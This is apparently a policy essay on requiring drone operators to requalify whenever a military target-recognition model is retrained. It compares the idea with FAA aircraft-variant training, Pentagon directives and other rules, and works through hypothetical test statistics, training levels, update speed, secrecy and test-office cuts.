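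An operator would have the same difficulty, because the weather, terrain and targets also change from day to day. They could miss a real update, or blame an update for a run of bad luck and stop trusting a model they understood well. The participants also had an advantage over an operator, because somebody kept asking them to look for a change.

Telling people about an update is therefore an obvious first step, but it isn't enough. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises earlier research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse. Other work it cites found that even a brief update notice could help users regain trust after a failure. That helps if the system deserves their trust, but an operator who regains confidence after reading "model updated" still doesn't know whether to double-check the bulldozers.

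Cars offer a comparison, since manufacturers can change how a driver-assistance system behaves through over-the-air software updates. Mohanty and colleagues describe a Tesla that suddenly swerved towards the median of a highway after an update in September 2023. The driver intervened in time, and several others reported similar problems. Such cases show that a change in behaviour can surprise a driver at a dangerous moment, but not how often this happens or whether a warning would have helped.

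### How close are these experiments to using a weapon?

The face recognition study is the closer of the two experiments to a weapon operator's situation, because participants judged images with help from a model that was sometimes wrong. But they were internet users with no training in the task, and their mistakes had no serious consequences. A trained operator knows what a tank looks like and may have other sources of information, such as a second sensor or a report from troops nearby. That could help them catch an error even when they don't know the model has changed.

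Other differences suggest that the problem could be worse with a weapon. In the game with Marvin, workers found out immediately whether each decision was right, and they had 75 objects on which to learn the new pattern. A weapon operator may never learn whether a distant vehicle was a military truck. If they don't attack, there may be nothing to investigate, and if they do, the wreckage may be in enemy territory.

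Marvin's errors also followed a simple rule. Bansal and colleagues found that people learned such rules more easily when the rules involved fewer features and did not vary at random. A real recogniser might fail on bulldozers only when they are partly hidden, the sun is low and the drone is above a certain height. An operator is unlikely to work that out from a few weeks of use. But an operator who never learned the old model's weaknesses has less to unlearn when the model changes.

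Training on the new version's errors is the remedy that matters most for qualification, but neither experiment compared people who had received it with people who had not. The experiments provide reasonable evidence that an unexplained update can harm performance and that people may fail to notice it, but they don't show how much a briefing or a practice session would help.

### A new variant and a retrained model compared

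An aircraft variant and a retrained recogniser both look familiar to a qualified person but behave differently from the version that person knows. The two cases differ in four ways that affect how well training can prepare the person.

| | Aircraft variant | Retrained recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone list the changes? | Usually, because engineers made each one deliberately | Only the changes that appear on the images somebody tested |
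| Can the user see them? | Often, as new switches, lights or displays | Rarely, because the labels and screen stay the same |
| Are the effects local? | Mostly, although systems can interact | Not necessarily, because every image passes through the same parameters |
| How often do they occur? | Years can pass between variants, and software releases come more often | As often as the developer has new data and permission to install an update |

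The first difference is the most serious. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that aircraft developers must connect each software function to a documented requirement and show by testing that the function meets it. A manufacturer can therefore start its list of differences from its own engineering records. The developer of a recogniser can record which images it added and how it trained the model, but that record does not show whether the model now confuses bulldozers with armoured vehicles.

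Visibility is a less clear difference between the two, because pilots couldn't see MCAS from the controls either. The FAA now requires training on MCAS, so aviation's method can handle a change that users can't see, as long as someone knows about it and tells them. When a recogniser is retrained, the developer may be as unaware of what changed as the operator.

A change is easier to teach when it applies only under a condition people can remember. MCAS, for example, worked only with the flaps up. The effects of retraining may not be limited in this way. Adding pictures of tanks in snow might change how the software labels tractors in summer, and an instructor who covered only snow would miss it.

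In the worked example, the new model kept about 96% of the old one's correct answers, so most of the operator's knowledge still applied, but the small part that no longer applied is difficult to find.

The frequency of retraining makes the other three differences harder to manage. A 737 pilot may fly the same variant for years and gradually learn how it behaves in unusual conditions. A recogniser's operator also needs time, and enough confirmed results, to learn which labels to double-check. If each new version arrives before then, the operator may always be working from habits learned on different models, some of which no longer apply.

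## What would version-specific qualification for retrained weapons require?

An armed force would need to identify each software version exactly, find out how its behaviour differed from the old version's, and test how well operators handled the new version before being trained on it. It could then decide how much training to require. The FAA takes similar steps for aircraft, and the procedure below adapts them to the drone's target recogniser. The procedure and the thresholds and test results in its examples are hypothetical.

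### Certifying weapons and certifying people

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, made an earlier case for certification in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She doubted that the "meaningful human control" campaigners had called for means much when a person has only seconds and poor information. In 1994, for example, American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board.

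Cummings proposed "meaningful human certification" instead. A senior decision-maker would certify that a target was legitimate and state under what conditions. The manufacturer and the armed force would also have to certify the weapon by showing in rigorous tests that it identified targets better than people did in similar circumstances. She thought weapons relying on machine-learning vision were far from meeting this standard in 2019.

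Her proposal covers the choice of target and the weapon, but it does not require operators to qualify on each version. That makes sense for a missile that needs no human input after launch. But the drone's operator still decides whether to attack, so safety also depends on what the operator knows about the recogniser's mistakes. Because retraining can introduce errors, a certificate for one version would be weak evidence about the next.

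It may be best to develop the rules for machines and operators together. Martos and Duerksen (2026), in *Recommended FAA Rules for a Generic, Remotely Piloted, Powered-Lift Vehicle*, recommend this for remotely piloted aircraft, because automation changes what a pilot needs to know. In their simulator, three people with no flying experience flew more safely and precisely with highly automated controls than three licensed pilots did with less automation. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that redesigning a machine can work better than training its user.

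### Fixing and naming the version

The developer first freezes the software and gives it a version number. The number must cover everything that can change a label on the screen, including the model's parameters, the program that prepares the camera image, the list of possible labels and the confidence threshold (the minimum score for displaying a label). If a technician lowered the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6, the operator would see more labels, and probably more wrong ones, even though nobody had retrained the model.

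The developer also computes a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one parameter. A unit can recompute the code to check that its drones have the version the testers examined. Every approval and training record would refer to this code, so none would apply to altered software. The training evaluators had no such safeguard when Boeing redesigned MCAS in 2016.

The screen should show the version number at all times, since it may be the only visible sign of an update.

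American forces already have some grounds to insist on fixed versions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the forces depend on unless the government knows and approves.

One aircraft may also carry several programs. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026) describes a three-hour flight in April 2026 in which Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ testbed switched between autonomy software from three companies. Anyone supervising such an aircraft would need to be qualified on all three programs and know which was in control. Investigators would need a log of when the software switched.

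### Running both versions on the same cases

Testers who do not work for the developer then run the old and new versions on the same labelled images. They record both outputs for every image and report the results by target type and conditions.

Suppose the operators know version 3, and the developer has produced version 4 to improve performance in snow. The testers get these results:

| Target and conditions | Images | Version 3 right, version 4 wrong | Version 3 wrong, version 4 right |
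|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles in snow | 300 | 3 | 96 |
| Armoured vehicles without snow | 600 | 6 | 12 |
| Tractors at dusk | 300 | 4 | 81 |
| Bulldozers in daylight | 300 | 9 | 6 |
| Bulldozers at dusk | 300 | 72 | 3 |
| All | 1,800 | 94 | 198 |

Version 4 gets 104 more images right than version 3, which raises the overall score by almost six percentage points. But it labels many bulldozers at dusk as armoured vehicles. It gets 75 of the 300 images of bulldozers at dusk wrong, while version 3 got only six wrong. An operator relying on experience with version 3 could trust the wrong label and kill a construction worker.

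The testers found this problem because they had a separate category for bulldozers at dusk. They could easily have missed an error that affected only yellow vehicles or only vehicles near water, so someone should also look through all 94 new errors for patterns the categories miss. Reports from operators can suggest further tests. The FAA added a feedback form to its training reports in 2025, and an armed force could do the same cheaply.

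### How many test images are enough?

Suppose testers find no newly introduced errors in some group of images. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *n* gives approximately:

*n* ≈ 3 / *p*

To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the testers need about 300 images with no such errors. For a rate below 0.1%, they need about 3,000. One error among the 300 would raise the upper limit on the rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

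These figures assume that the images are independent and represent what the weapon will encounter in use. Three hundred frames from one video of one bulldozer are closer to a single test than to 300. The formula also cannot account for an enemy who looks for ways to fool the new version, so testers need to search for those ways separately.

Each group needs its own images, so the total grows quickly. Eight vehicle types in six sets of conditions make 48 groups. The 1% standard requires 300 images per group, or 14,400 in total, and the 0.1% standard would require 144,000.

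Even then, some groups would pass by luck. If the new version introduced errors at a rate of 1% in all 48 groups, two or three of them would probably show none in testing. Testers should therefore collect more images for the groups where a mistake would be most serious, such as buses and ambulances.

The testers should not share their test images with the developer. A developer who trained the model on those images could get an excellent test result without making the weapon any safer.

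### Giving untrained operators the new version

To find out how people will respond to the new errors, which an image test cannot show, the evaluators recruit operators who are qualified on version 3 and know nothing about how version 4 behaves. The FAA does much the same when it has pilots fly a candidate aircraft without training on it.

Suppose 20 operators each judge 60 recorded scenes with version 3 and then 60 similar scenes with version 4. Each set includes 12 bulldozers at dusk, far more than an operator would normally meet, so the operators make 240 decisions about bulldozers with each version. They wrongly approve four attacks on bulldozers with version 3 and 45 with version 4.

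A comparison group of 20 other operators uses version 3 for both sets. If they also do worse on the second set, tiredness or harder images may explain part of the first group's increase in mistakes. The evaluators could tell half of the first group that the software is new. If those operators make as many mistakes as the half who weren't told, telling operators about an update is not enough.

An operator who trusts the label once will probably trust it again, so the 240 decisions are not independent tests. To estimate how many operators would have trouble, the evaluators have to count operators rather than decisions. If all 20 had passed, the evaluators could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of all operators would fail. To bring that limit below 5%, they would need to test 59 operators without a failure.

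Operators need to behave normally during the trial, so a poor result should not affect their careers. The FAA has a similar rule that pilots who fail a check in its own evaluations keep their certificates.

### Grading the change

The evaluators can then choose a level of training. The FAA's five levels need new descriptions for a recogniser, because the operator has to learn about its mistakes and seldom about new controls:

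| Level | When it applies | Training | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Untrained operators do as well as before, and nobody is in danger if they forget the notice | A short notice | None at the time |
| B | Operators need to know about certain errors but can apply the knowledge without practice | A lesson with example images | Questions about which labels to double-check |
| C | Operators need practice to recognise the affected cases | Recorded scenes with the new version, followed by the right answers | A scored set of unfamiliar scenes |
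| D | Operators must deal with the errors while doing other urgent tasks | Simulated missions | A scored simulated mission |
| E | Experience with the old version is misleading in so many cases that operators need to start again | The full operator course | The full qualification check |

As in aviation, the evaluators could set the training and checking levels separately. They would also have to give more weight to mistakes that could lead to a wrongful attack.

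Version 4 can't be Level A, because operators who forgot the notice could attack civilians. Suppose the developer proposes Level B. The evaluators give the lesson to 20 new operators, who still wrongly approve 22 attacks in the same 240 scenes. They know about the bulldozers but don't always recognise the situation in time. After a Level C session, another 20 operators wrongly approve five. That is close to the four mistakes with version 3, so Level C seems to be enough.

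That doesn't mean the armed force should install version 4. The operators now have to make up for a recogniser that gets a quarter of these images wrong, and they may do so less carefully after a long night. Unless the unit urgently needs the improvement in snow, the developer should probably retrain the model on more images of bulldozers and submit version 5. The evaluators therefore need the power to reject an update as well as to require training for it.

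### Recording who may use which version

After the training and the check, the unit records the operator's name, the version they used before, the version they learned, the level and the date. The previous version matters because operators moving from different versions may need different courses.

US forces may soon have an obvious place to keep these records. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a Pentagon team had until 4 December 2026 to direct the services on career fields and ratings for robotics. A "rating" here is an occupation, such as electrician, not a pilot's type rating. A career field could make someone clearly responsible for training standards, but an operator could belong to it for years without learning how the latest version behaves.

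The drone's control station can enforce the rule. When an operator signs in, the station compares their records with the installed version. If the operator isn't qualified, the station hides the recogniser's target labels but still shows the video and lets the operator fly. A commander could override the restriction in an emergency, and the station would record the commander's name and reason.

Guidance alone might not have this effect. Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that a congressional watchdog found military AI projects don't always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines. The projects surveyed included target recognition.

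### Currency and moving back

Pilots stay current partly by making takeoffs and landings. But an operator may never find out which of a recogniser's labels were wrong, so hours of use are a poor measure of whether the operator still knows the recogniser's weaknesses.

A better rule would require a short practice session with known answers, perhaps every 90 days, concentrating on cases where the versions differ. The 90-day interval comes from the FAA's rule on recent takeoffs and landings, and there is no evidence that it suits recognisers. An armed force could test operators 30, 90 and 180 days after training and set the interval by how much they had forgotten.

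Operators also need to qualify when they return to an older version. The testers already have most of the information they need for this, because they can read the table of results in the other direction. Moving from version 4 back to version 3 introduces errors on the 198 images that only version 4 gets right, 177 of which show armoured vehicles in snow or tractors at dusk. That is twice as many new errors as the original update introduced, and they occur on different images.

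An operator who once qualified on version 3 may need only a refresher, while one who started on version 4 would have to learn version 3's weaknesses for the first time. An operator who uses both versions in the same week has the hardest task and should probably see a reminder of the main differences when signing in.

### Comparing with the version an operator last learned

Small updates can add up to a large change. Suppose an armed force assigns Level A to any update that introduces errors in less than 2% of the images in every group. Each month, an update introduces errors in five of the 300 images of bulldozers at dusk (1.7%) and corrects no earlier errors. Every update qualifies for Level A, but after six months the recogniser gets 30 more of these images wrong, or 10% of the group. By then, the operators have read six notices, each describing a change that seemed unimportant.

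Changes can also cancel out. If version 5 starts labelling fire engines as missile launchers and version 6 stops, an operator moving from version 4 to version 6 doesn't need to know about the error, and reading the notices for both updates would only give them irrelevant information to remember.

The testers should therefore compare each new version with the one an operator last trained on. Reading a Level A notice should not count as training here, or the baseline for comparison would shift to a slightly worse version every month. The FAA's March 2019 comparison of two MAX software releases had a similar weakness.

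Testers can reduce the computing this requires by saving every version's output for every image, which lets them compare any two versions without running them again. They still need to keep the old versions to run on any images they add later.

### Version pairs and training hours

If five versions are in service and an operator may move from any of them to any other, there are 5 × 4 = 20 possible moves, counting each direction separately. With six versions there would be 30, and with 12 there would be 132.

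Running the image test once on each of the five versions provides the data for all 20 moves from one version to another. Trials with operators are much more expensive, so the evaluators should hold them only for moves that will happen. Retiring old versions also reduces the number of trials, because with two versions in service there are only two moves to evaluate, one in each direction.

Training takes time as well. Suppose 500 operators receive an update every month and spend two hours on training and checking each time:

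500 operators × 12 updates × 2 hours = 12,000 hours a year

That is 24 hours per operator, or three working days. The calculation assumes that every operator trains on every update, and it leaves out instructors' time, travel and repeat attempts. If nine of the 12 updates needed only a ten-minute notice, the total would fall to 3,750 hours, so grading updates accurately could save more than two-thirds of the time.

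The evaluation also requires many operators. The trial of version 4 involved 80 people, including the comparison group and both versions of the course. Repeating it every month would require 960 participants a year, or almost two trials for each of the 500 operators. An armed force might have to use smaller groups for minor updates and accept less certain results.

### What existing rules already require

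Several existing rules deal with software that changes after approval. They mostly apply to the product, and none of them makes an operator qualify on each version:

| Rule | When it applies to a change | What it does for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 text | Retesting after changes, and new senior approval for some substantial ones | Requires training, but not for a particular version |
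| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | Legal review of new weapons, and of modified ones as many states apply it | Nothing directly, though reviewers can take training into account |
| UN Regulation 156 | Software updates to road vehicles | Provides information about the update |
| US change plans for medical devices | Changes that the regulator has approved in advance | Provides information about the update |

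#### US Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) comes closest to the procedure described here. It requires appropriate further testing of changes made after a weapon's initial operational testing, to make sure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The department clearly expects frequent changes, because it also requires testers to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the software with new data.

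But the drone could pass a narrow test of its safety features, such as its abort button and the limits on where it can attack, and still mislabel bulldozers. Under the directive, testers must also identify "other relevant changes", which could include new errors, but they don't have to compare the two versions case by case.

Under the directive, a modified autonomous weapon needs new approval from senior officials if its algorithms, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from those they approved before. This requirement would not apply to the drone, which counts as semi-autonomous because the recogniser only suggests targets and a person selects them.

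The deputy secretary of defence can waive senior review in urgent cases. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, Congress has since required the department to report any waiver within 30 days.

The directive requires the services to certify that operators have been trained in what a system can do, and to review that training periodically so that operators understand the system's limitations. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the screen and controls must also be "readily understandable to trained operators". But the directive doesn't tie the certification to a software version, so an operator who trained on version 3 could still count as trained after the unit installed version 4. The department could fix this by having each certification name a version and lapse when the system's behaviour changes.

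Another gap is that the directive excludes unarmed drones, so a scout drone's recogniser might direct artillery fire without falling under these rules. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, argues that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the department took this advice, the retesting and training rules could apply to the recogniser wherever it was used.

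The rules may have changed since 2023. On 5 June 2026, the White House ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the department how it would prevent friendly fire and civilian harm if the update shortened testing or limited operators' judgement. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee had also approved a defence bill with its own rules on autonomous weapons and human judgement.

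The White House's memorandum also ordered a training curriculum on AI and standard methods for testing it, both within 120 days. General AI training could teach operators why updates introduce errors, but they would still need to learn which errors their own version had. The test methods may be more useful here, especially if they require testers to compare versions on the same cases.

#### Legal review of weapons

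Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. It doesn't define when a modified weapon counts as new. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of modifications to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

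The Lieber Institute explains that reviewers used to deal mainly with hardware and fairly static software. For newer weapons, they need evidence that the software behaves predictably, and rapid over-the-air updates make it harder to keep that evidence current. Comparing version 4 with version 3, for example, would help them check whether their earlier conclusions still hold.

An Article 36 review can affect operators indirectly. If, for example, lawyers conclude that units can lawfully use version 4 near a town only if operators confirm every armoured vehicle with a second sensor, the armed force has to teach operators to do so. But Article 36 places its duty on the state, and a state could complete the review without checking whether any particular operator had learned this step.

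#### Software numbers for vehicles

UN Regulation 156, which many countries outside the United States apply, covers software updates to road vehicles. Manufacturers can use a software identification number to link a vehicle's software to a particular safety approval. The number for the steering rules in UN Regulation 79, for example, is called R79SWIN. An inspector can read the number electronically and check that the approval covers the installed software.

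An armed force would need a stricter version of this number. The manufacturer has to change it only when an update requires a new or extended approval, so the number may stay the same after an update the manufacturer considers minor. A weapon's identifier should change with every update, because whoever judges a change minor may be wrong.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to be able to tell the user, before an update, what it is for and how it changes the vehicle's functions. This is roughly a Level A notice. The driver doesn't have to take a lesson or a test, and their licence stays valid whatever the new software does.

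#### Pre-approved changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a "predetermined change control plan" for medical software that developers may want to retrain. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test them, and what risks they carry. After approval, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time. For example, it might retrain a tumour-detection program on scans from more hospitals and release the new version if it passes the agreed tests.

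The FDA expects the plan to cover how the manufacturer will tell users about updates. But it approves a plan for the device and doesn't require every radiologist to qualify on the new version.

This approach could make version-specific qualification much quicker, because an armed force and a developer could agree on the grading rules before retraining begins. They might assign Level A if operators given no new training made no more mistakes than before, and if the software introduced errors on no more than 2% of the images in any group, compared with the version operators last trained on. A rate between 2% and 10% would require a trial of a Level B lesson, and a version with a higher rate would go back to the developer or undergo a full evaluation. Even 2% would be far too high for groups such as ambulances. Testers would also need more than 300 images per group to apply the 2% limit reliably.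 If they found five new errors in 300 images, or 1.7%, the true rate could still be about 3.5%.

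## Could qualification keep pace with updates and resist pressure to skip it?

The US Navy can now retrain the software its underwater drones use to find sea mines in about six days. An FSB evaluation of an aircraft takes weeks at best, and the final report can take a year. An armed force could qualify operators much faster than that, but probably not fast enough for every weapon. It would also have to stop its commanders and suppliers from skipping the process. In the United States this would be hard, because the Pentagon has made speed a priority and cut most of the civilian posts in its independent test office.

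### How fast armed forces retrain

The best-documented case is Project AMMO, which the Navy began in 2022 with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. Underwater drones scan the seabed with sonar, a target recogniser flags shapes that could be mines, and sailors review the images. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the recogniser often needs retraining for new waters, because detecting an object on sand is different from detecting one among rocks or debris. The Navy used to take the drones out of the water to update them, and deploying a new version of the recogniser took six months. It can now send the new version to a drone that has surfaced, and deployment takes less than a week.

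Verdict cites a similar figure from DIU, "just a few days". *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs*, by the contractor Domino Data Lab, puts the retraining itself at six days, down from 12 months. The retraining figure is the company's own, but its deployment figure agrees with the Navy's.

The project has also grown, from a $16.5 million award in April 2025 (Axios, *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push*, 2025) to a $99.7 million contract in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones*). The Navy intends to use the technology in the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran has mined. Domino's chief executive said that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones "in a week rather than a year".

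These figures show how quickly the Navy can retrain a model, not how often it does. A unit that changed oceans twice a year might need only two new versions, while a unit whose enemy kept laying new kinds of mine might want a new version every week.

Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for detecting vehicles and people in drone video, started more slowly. The team labelled more than 150,000 images by hand and gave analysts its first algorithms just over six months after the project received funding (Allen, 2017). Early detections were about 50% accurate, according to Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War*. The team sent engineers to work beside users and improve the software on the spot, an approach it called "field to learn". It also tried to retrain algorithms at remote bases, but had many technical problems.

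Letting users find the faults was reasonable for Maven. Allen explains that experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a problem where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be disastrous. Relying on users to find faults is much riskier once an operator uses the labels to choose targets.

In January 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War (2026), issued an AI strategy that requires the latest models to reach its forces within 30 days of their public release. Its head, Pete Hegseth, made this a primary criterion for buying models. The deadline applies to the most advanced models from commercial AI companies, not to a target recogniser that a contractor retrains for one drone. But Hegseth also called more generally for "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt".

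Approval can take longer than that. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, has invited companies to put their vision models through a 90-day accreditation process. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reported that the NGA had accredited two models before opening the process to more participants.

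| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| Retraining an AMMO model (Domino Data Lab) | 6 days, previously 12 months |
| Deploying an AMMO model to a drone (Bloomberg) | Less than a week, previously 6 months |
| Deploying a new commercial AI model (Department of War) | Goal of 30 days from public release |
| Accrediting a vision model at NGA (ISS Tracker) | 90 days |
| FSB in 2020, from tests of the revised MAX to the final report | About 2 months |
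| FSB in 2016–17, from the first MAX tests to the report | About a year |

A developer who needed six days per version could produce 10 more versions during a two-month evaluation, and 15 during NGA's 90 days.

The comparison is a little unfair to the FAA, because an FSB evaluation that overlaps with flight testing doesn't necessarily delay anything. In 2016 the FSB reached its provisional decision on the MAX within seven weeks of starting its tests.

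### What could fit into a week?

For a recogniser, much of the evaluation is quick. A computer can run two versions on thousands of saved images overnight. Evaluators might then spend a day reviewing the new errors, two days running a trial with operators, and two more preparing and teaching a lesson. The update would reach operators about a week after the developer finished it, if nothing went wrong and the evaluators had operators, simulators and test images ready.

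Getting test images may be the hardest part. If the Navy moves its drones to a rocky seabed, the testers need images of that seabed, and somebody has to find out which shapes in them are mines, perhaps by sending down a diver or another drone. The developer needs labelled images too, and will want to train on all of them.

The testers could set some of the images aside before training begins. But images from a single survey look alike, so the new model would probably score better on them than on images taken a few miles away. A short evaluation can therefore produce a precise score that doesn't apply to the seabed where the model will be used.

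Starting earlier would help more than rushing the tests. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon involve testers when it first plans how to acquire a weapon, and test in repeated short rounds. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. In August 2026 two Democratic members of Congress wrote in a letter, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), that the Pentagon had not yet acted on any of the recommendations.

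### When the enemy adapts every week

Delay can also get people killed. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at NGA, argues that slow approval processes "freeze models in time" while enemies change their equipment and camouflage. Pierson warns that a model trained on a fixed set of images can quickly go out of date.

Suppose an enemy covers its tanks with a new kind of netting. A drone unit passes 100 tanks a week, and its old recognition software now finds only 50 of them. The retrained version finds 90, but operators who haven't trained on it wrongly approve three attacks a week instead of one. Waiting two weeks for training would prevent four wrongful attacks but leave 80 more tanks unfound, any of which could kill the unit's own soldiers.

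Hegseth's strategy would favour speed here. In it he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", without explaining what he meant by "alignment". He could be right about the netting. But a general rule in favour of speed would also approve an update that improves the score by half a percentage point and confuses bulldozers with tanks.

The unit may also be able to get most of the benefit and avoid most of the risk by using the new version to find possible tanks but forbidding operators to treat its label as confirmation. Operators would have to confirm each target some other way, such as with a second sensor or a report from troops nearby. This takes longer per target, but the unit could start doing it on the day the update arrived.

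Grouping less urgent changes into fewer releases would reduce the burden of qualifying operators. With one combined update a month, operators would learn 12 sets of differences a year instead of 52, and they would not have to learn about an error that one week's retraining of the software introduced and the next week's removed. However, an improvement would wait about 15 days on average to be installed, compared with three or four days under weekly updates. That delay matters little if the update labels tractors slightly better, but it matters a lot if the current software has stopped recognizing half the tanks.

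For the tanks, a commander could use an emergency waiver. It should name the version, the unit and the reason, and expire after, say, 30 days. Only a more senior officer should be able to renew it. The unit would train its operators during the 30 days, so the waiver would only postpone the training.

On the expiry date, it would be safer to keep the new version and hide its labels from anyone who had not completed the training than to return the drones to the old version automatically. If the drones went back, operators who had spent a month with the new version would face another unannounced change, and the netting would fool the recogniser again.

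An expiry date is useful because temporary measures tend to last. The FAA was still relying on the written notice it issued after Lion Air 610, in place of new software, when Ethiopian 302 crashed four months later. A January deadline would have made the FAA decide again whether the notice was enough, though it would not have produced the software any sooner.

An armed force can also limit training to changes above a set threshold and to the operators they affect. If a new software version makes new errors only in snow, a unit in the desert can postpone the training until it is ordered to move. The unit's records would have to show that its operators had not yet had this training, or one could be sent to Norway while qualified only for the desert.

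### Telling operators what the enemy must not know

A list of a recogniser's mistakes would be very useful to an enemy. If a recogniser often labels tanks with branches on their roofs as lorries, an enemy who knows this will put branches on its tanks. Armed forces therefore have a good reason to keep failure data secret, and operators may not see it.

The Pentagon has recently become more secretive about test results in general. In July 2026, *The Bunker* (2026), a newsletter from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reported that the Pentagon had blocked the release of the GAO's entire annual report on the F-35 fighter. The GAO said this was the first time in two decades of F-35 reports that the Pentagon had restricted one in this way.

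The Pentagon also took the annual reports of its test office, DOT&E, off the public web. Readers now need a Defense Department access card, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The concern is plausible, since AI can combine scattered details much faster than a person can. But the Pentagon removed reports that had been public for years, which an adversary could easily have saved. POGO found that the files were still on the website on 17 August, though the links to them were gone, and posted its own copies.

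American operators can still read the reports despite this restriction, because service members generally have access cards. But it is harder for journalists, researchers and voters to notice when a known fault has been left out of the training course, as happened with the Patriot crews of 2003.

Operators need much less than the full error data. An instructor can tell them to double-check every armoured vehicle at dusk without revealing how often the model fails or why. Training with practice scenes leaves even less in writing, because operators learn which cases to doubt by working through examples. Frequent retraining of the model also helps a little, since a captured lesson about version 4 may be worthless once version 6 is in service.

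Allies are harder to deal with. The British, who lost a Tornado and its crew to an American Patriot battery, needed to know which flight paths looked like a missile's at least as much as the Americans did. An armed force that shares its airspace with allies has to tell them about some of its software's weaknesses or accept more such deaths.

Secrecy also keeps information from developers. Pierson writes that classification rules routinely deny them the data they need for retraining, and that the problem is worst for identifying targets, where it can matter whether a tank is a T-72 or a T-90. An operator might notice the confusion with bulldozers in the first week but report it on a classified network that the developer can't use.

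The January strategy could help with this. Hegseth authorised the department's chief AI office to order the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and gave anyone who refuses a request from that office seven days to justify the refusal. If instructors and testers counted as such users, they could get the failure data too.

### Who gets to call a change minor?

The people who know an update best usually want to install it quickly. Boeing wanted to keep differences training for the 737 MAX at Level B. A weapons developer might lose a contract if qualification delayed an update, and a commander might have to wait several weeks for a better weapon.

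The January strategy adds to this pressure in the programmes it covers. Fast deployment is a primary criterion for awarding contracts to companies that supply AI models. The leaders of the department's seven priority AI projects must report monthly on measures that include deployment speed. If the reports leave out errors introduced by updates, a leader who holds back a bad update may look worse than one who installs it.

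The strategy also lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". It creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board could therefore waive a qualification rule that existed only in Pentagon policy, and the strategy sets no expiry date for waivers. Congress would have to write the rule into law to protect it from the board.

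The FAA's method in effect treats an unlisted difference as a similarity. An armed force could change that default and treat every update as major until independent testers had shown otherwise, which would leave less room for argument. The developer's opinion that a change was small would then not count, although the developer could still save time by supplying good data.

If evaluators can't test every update, they can test some at random. Suppose they fully test one in five of the updates that a developer calls minor. A developer who wrongly called ten updates minor would have an 89% chance of being caught at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89), while one who did so once would have only a 20% chance. Random checks would therefore discourage developers from habitually understating changes, but they could easily miss a single disastrous case like MCAS, which was one function in one aircraft.

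### The Pentagon's shrinking test office

In civil aviation, Boeing builds the aircraft, airlines fly it and the FAA approves it. These roles were separate in 2016, though imperfectly. A military service often buys the weapon, uses it, and decides how to train and certify its operators. If an officer thinks an update needs more training, the colleagues who want the update may include that officer's superiors.

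DOT&E partly makes up for this. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over poor weapons testing, and its director reports to the head of the department and to Congress rather than to the services. The office doesn't qualify operators, but it is the most obvious existing body to check whether a service has evaluated a new version properly.

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, with at most one senior executive. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) says an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons to the forces. The office would also have 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025).

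Estimates of the cut vary with the starting figure. Defense One counted 94 employees before the cut, so the reduction is about half if the new total includes the 15 service members. The GAO counted 126 authorised civilian posts, which puts the reduction at more than three-quarters. Most of the difference is probably due to vacant posts.

Former officials told Defense One that DOT&E's second opinions might get worse, but that safety might not suffer. The services still run their own operational tests, even though the office is smaller.

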